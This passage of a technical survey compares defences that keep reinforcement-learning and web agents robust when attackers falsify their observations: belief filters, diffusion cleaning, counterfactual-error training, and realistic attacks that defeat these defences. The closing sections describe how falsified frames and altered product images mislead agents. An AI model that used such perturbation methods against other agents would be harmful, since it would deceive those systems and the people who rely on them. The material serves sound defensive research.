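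Here $l_r$ and $l_p$ limit how fast rewards and transition probabilities change with the state, and $|S|$ is the number of states. The factor $2\epsilon$ appears because the report can be $\epsilon$ from the true state, and the worst state the agent considers can be another $\epsilon$ from the report.

The bound is very loose. With $\gamma=0.99$ the first fraction is 19,900. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no attack can lower the discounted return by more than 100, so even with $l_p=0$ the bound is informative only if a shift of $\epsilon$ changes the reward by less than about 0.0025. The bound also applies to the full set of states within $\epsilon$ of the report, not to the smaller learned sets that Sun and Zheng use in their experiments.

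### Learned sets and cleaned images

For a position in continuous space, the set $M_t$ can have a shape that is hard to compute. Sun and Zheng approximate it with a particle filter, which keeps 30 weighted guesses and updates them with a recurrent neural network after each action and report. A second network turns each guess into a predicted state, and these 30 predictions replace the exact set. They train the filter on 30 runs of a random agent facing a random attacker. They call the resulting agent BP-DQN.

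A random attacker's errors tend to cancel out. If each reported coordinate is off by a random amount of up to 0.5, the average of ten reports, corrected for the agent's own moves, is typically off by about 0.09. But if the adversary always pushes in the same direction, the average can be off by 0.5. A filter that has learned to average could then exclude the true position. In the row of cells, wrongly excluding cell 6 loses 230, while correctly excluding it gains only 9. The exact update can't make this mistake as long as the adversary stays within its limit.

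Sun and Zheng's version for video games, DP-DQN, uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images step by step. They train it on frames from 30 clean runs. When a report arrives, the agent runs a few denoising steps to produce four cleaned images, then picks the action whose worst-case value across the four is highest.

The cleaning works because changing each pixel by a small amount usually creates an image that the game could never show. For example, a white bar in Pong always has brightness 236. An attack limited to 15 levels per pixel can turn the bar into a mottled pattern between 221 and 251, but the ball stays where it was. The diffusion model removes the mottling without any history. It relies on the observation being a real frame plus noise, whereas the particle filter learns to correct the false positions a random attacker produces.

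### Results in the grid world, Pong and Freeway

The grid world is 10 by 10 units with walls, and the agent moves 0.5 units per step for up to 100 steps. With a budget of 0.5, the adversary can shift each reported coordinate by up to the length of one step. The table gives average returns over ten episodes.

| Agent | No attack | Gradient attack | PA-AD |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard DQN | 157 | −53 | −36 |
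| SA-DQN | 21 | −100 | −68 |
| BP-DQN | 163 | 176 | 177 |

BP-DQN can't really benefit from being attacked. The starting positions are random, and ten episodes are too few to distinguish an average of 163 from one of 177. Its lowest average was 114, under a third attack called MinBest, and the standard deviation there was also 114.

Both parts of the method matter here. Under the gradient attack, the pessimistic rule without the particle filter averaged −71, and an ordinary DQN acting on the filter's prediction averaged 46. But in Pong, cleaning the images accounts for almost all of the method's performance. An ordinary DQN with cleaned images scored 18.8 under PA-AD with a budget of 15 levels, compared with 19.3 for the full method and −21 for the pessimistic rule alone.

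The next table compares agents without an attack and under PA-AD at 15 levels. DP-DQN-F uses a faster diffusion model than DP-DQN-O.

| Agent | Pong | Pong, attacked | Freeway | Freeway, attacked | Frames per second in Pong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SA-DQN | 21.0 | −20.0 | 30.0 | 0.0 | 502 |
| WocaR-DQN | 21.0 | −21.0 | 31.2 | 21.6 | 635 |
| DP-DQN-O | 19.9 | 19.3 | 28.8 | 28.8 | 6.6 |
| DP-DQN-F | 20.8 | 18.2 | 31.2 | 28.9 | 93 |

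WocaR scores 21.6 in Freeway, but an agent that always moves forward scores about the same. DP-DQN-O loses about a point in ordinary Pong and is too slow for many real-time uses. Training on Pong took 43 to 50 hours on one graphics card, about as long as WocaR. BP-DQN took about 9 hours in the grid world, three times as long as SA-DQN.

Sun and Zheng describe the cleaning as independent of the attack budget, because an agent trained at only one budget still works at a budget of 15. But they chose different test settings for different attacks. In Pong, the noise that DP-DQN-F adds before cleaning ranges from 1 to 10 levels depending on the attack, and a real defender wouldn't know which setting to use. This matters less for DP-DQN-O, because they found that extra denoising steps slow the agent down but don't lower its score.

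The method also relies on clean training. When Sun and Zheng trained the grid-world policy under attack and kept only the filter's 30 runs clean, the policy's return under PA-AD fell from 177 to 13. They call the losses from noisy training small, which is fair for Freeway but not for the grid world.

### Adversarial counterfactual error

Belaire and colleagues define the adversarial counterfactual error as $V(r)-U(b)$, where both terms are returns of the same policy. $V(r)$ is the return when there is no adversary and the report $r$ is true, and $U(b)$ is the return when the adversary is present and the agent's belief is $b$.

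They approximate it with a recursion. If the policy chooses action $a$, then

$$\delta(r,b)=R(r,a)-R(b,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[\delta(r',b')\big],$$

where $R(b,a)$ is the reward averaged over the belief. The first two terms compare what the action would earn if the report were true with what it earns on average over the states the agent might really be in. The last term adds the expected future differences.

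The shuttle example confirms this. Suppose the shuttle acts on whatever its receiver shows, and the adversary always shows the next stop. At stop 1 the receiver shows 2, so the shuttle docks for stop 2 and earns 0, though it would earn 1 if the report were true. The same happens at every stop, so $\delta=1+0.9\,\delta$ and $\delta=10$. This equals the difference between the shuttle's return of 10 without the adversary and 0 with it.

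The recursion is exact here because the next report is 3 whether the shuttle is really at stop 2 or only appears to be. In general, the adversary also changes the probabilities of the next report. If this change has a total variation distance of at most $\Xi$, the recursion is off by at most

$$\frac{\gamma K\,\Xi}{1-\gamma},$$

where $K$ is the largest value of any state. For $\gamma=0.99$ and $K=100$ this is $9{,}900\,\Xi$, so the bound is useful only for very small changes. Total variation also counts two different next states as completely different even if they are almost identical. Belaire and colleagues therefore prove a second bound that uses the distance between states, which suits smooth problems better.

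### A belief without transition probabilities

Belaire and colleagues replace the exact belief with a belief $b(r)$ that depends only on the current report and the agent's policy. A neural network can then learn $\delta(r)$ from simulated reports, and training maximizes the agent's ordinary return minus 0.2 times $\delta$. This method doesn't need a transition model, but the program still has to calculate rewards for candidate states the agent never visited.

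They form the belief from ten random states within $\epsilon$ of the report, in one of two ways. The first, A2B, assumes that the attacker prefers reports that greatly change the agent's action probabilities. It weights each candidate $s$ by $e^{D(s,r)}$, where $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the action probabilities on $s$ differ from those on $r$.

The second, A3B, also asks whether the attacker could have done better. If the true state were $s$, a 50-step gradient search would find a strong attack $\nu(s)$. The score

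$$z(s)=\frac{D(r,s)}{D(\nu(s),s)}$$

compares the effect of the actual report with the effect of that attack, and the weight is $e^{z(s)}$. Suppose the strongest attack has an effect of 1 on each of two candidates, while the actual report has an effect of 0.9 on the first and 0.2 on the second. The weights are $e^{0.9}=2.46$ and $e^{0.2}=1.22$, giving beliefs of 0.67 and 0.33.

This is a much weaker inference than Bayes' rule. If the search finds the strongest attack, every score lies between 0 and 1, so no candidate can have more than $e\approx2.7$ times the weight of another. Both methods also give the lowest possible weight to the possibility that the report is true, because a true report doesn't change the agent's action. But in the two-step game, the adversary's best strategy was to lie in one state and tell the truth in another, so the same report could come from either.

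A wrong belief has different consequences in the two methods. BP-DQN uses its belief at every step, so an attacker can try to manipulate it while the agent is acting. Belaire and colleagues use the belief only in training, and the trained agent reacts directly to the reported observation. If real attackers follow a different rule from the one assumed in training, the agent will have learned to avoid the wrong risks.

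### Results on roads and robots

Belaire and colleagues trained five agents per method and tested each for 50 episodes. On a highway driving task, A3B scored 23.8 without an attack and 22.6 under a ten-step gradient attack. Standard PPO fell from 24.8 to 15.2 and WocaR from 21.5 to 6.2.

The walking robots provide a harder test because PA-AD plans ahead. These are the returns under that attack:

| Agent | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
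|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard PPO | 167 | 427 | −388 | −121 |
| WocaR | 2,387 | 3,895 | 4,148 | 2,779 |
| A2B | 2,441 | 3,997 | 4,393 | 2,821 |
| A3B | 2,580 | 4,931 | 4,478 | 3,205 |
| Protected, adapting | 2,896 | 5,803 | 4,411 | 4,312 |

The Protected method trains several policies and learns which to use over hundreds of test episodes. It beats A3B on three of four robots, but does worse on all four without this adaptation. Belaire and colleagues argue that a self-driving car can't rely on such trial and error.

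It is less clear that the inferred beliefs explain A3B's success. On HalfCheetah, using two candidate states instead of ten made almost no difference. Belaire and colleagues attribute this to the weighting, which they say favours extreme values, but A3B's weights can differ by at most a factor of 2.7. Training may work mainly because it discourages actions whose reward depends heavily on small errors in the state. Comparing A3B with a version that gives all candidates equal weight would help settle this.

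Remembering two observations instead of one also added little, raising an agent's return on HalfCheetah from 4,986 to 5,002 under an attack that maximises the change in action probabilities. The number of combinations to consider grows exponentially with the length of the history, so Belaire and colleagues leave longer histories to later work. Most of their agents trained on a single graphics card, and the robot agents trained for 900 episodes. Not having to train an adversary saves computation, although forming one A3B belief from ten candidates takes 500 gradient steps.

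The scores in this paper don't always agree with those elsewhere. WocaR scored 20 in Pong under a gradient attack with a budget of 0.1, but Sun and Zheng measured −21 at 15/255, or about 0.06. If both papers scale pixels from 0 to 1, the attack with the larger budget did far less harm, so the attacks or the trained agents must differ considerably.

### Realistic reports defeat the cleaning

Sun and Zheng noted in 2024 that nobody had built a strong attacker against the agent's belief. Their laboratory published one for images in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The attack replaces the limit on pixel changes with a requirement that the false frames look realistic. One version alters part of the scene, for instance by removing a pedestrian from a crossing. The other shows the agent a consistent series of events that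 gradually departs from what is really happening, so that a car appears to have already passed the crossing.

The table gives the scores when the attacker falsifies every frame, first for the altered scene and then for the consistent false story. AirSim is a driving simulator, and DMBP is another diffusion defence, which reconstructs the state from recent history.

| Agent | Pong | Freeway | AirSim |
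|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard DQN, no attack | 21.0 | 34.1 | 40.3 |
| SA-DQN | −21.0 / −20.8 | 19.4 / 19.4 | 5.4 / 3.7 |
| DP-DQN | −20.6 / −21.0 | 21.8 / 10.6 | 18.8 / 4.8 |
| DMBP | −14.0 / −20.6 | 22.0 / 19.2 | 20.8 / 6.2 |

Under older attacks, DP-DQN still scored 26.8 to 30.8 in Freeway. Those results remain valid for the attacks tested, but DP-DQN did well because the noise was easy to recognise. If a false frame already looks real, there is no visible noise to remove. The pessimistic rule doesn't help either, because the four cleaned versions all come from the same false frame and can all show the same empty crossing. The agent can only be cautious if at least one of its candidate frames shows the pedestrian.

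Sun and colleagues find that existing attacks achieve at most two of three aims: changing the meaning of a frame, fitting the agent's earlier observations, and staying close to the truth. In principle, this lets the defender check for inconsistencies. If a pedestrian suddenly vanishes, the new frame doesn't fit the previous one, and a single trustworthy observation can reveal that a series of observations is false. But DMBP uses the history and still lost badly, so having the information isn't enough. Kaplowitz and colleagues' solver computes approximate equilibria and can handle false observations of this kind, but only in small games.

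Nobody has yet tested A3B against these attacks. Its beliefs cover only states within a fixed distance of the report, so they may leave out the true state when the attacker changes a large part of the image.

### Cleaning what web agents see

In November 2026, Lin, Guo and colleagues tested diffusion cleaning on agents that read web pages as images, in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*. The agent had to choose one of five products, and the attacker altered the photo of a wrong one. With cleaning, the agent chose correctly on 85% of the 60 attacked pages. Diffusion cleaning reduced accuracy on clean pages by 3 percentage points. With simple filters such as JPEG compression, set to reduce it by no more than that, the agent chose correctly on at most 40% of attacked pages. The faster of two versions of diffusion cleaning took about a second to clean a page once, and the agent combined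 four cleaned copies.

Accuracy on questions about text in photographs fell by 36 points when the program first shrank images to the size the diffusion model was built for, compared with 4 points at full resolution. On web pages, estimating the location or strength of the attack from the image worked no better than using a fixed amount of noise.

The attackers in the 85% result knew the agent's model but not its defence, so the result doesn't show how well cleaning would work against an attacker who had studied it. For example, on the photographs with text, an agent defended by one JPEG filter was 70.6% accurate under attack. Its accuracy fell to 58.5% when Lin and colleagues added an attack prepared for a wider range of compression levels, including the filter's. They therefore require that a defence also work against attackers who know it. By that standard the choice of defence is still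 open, and Mohan and colleagues likewise concluded in June 2026 that no defence works well everywhere.
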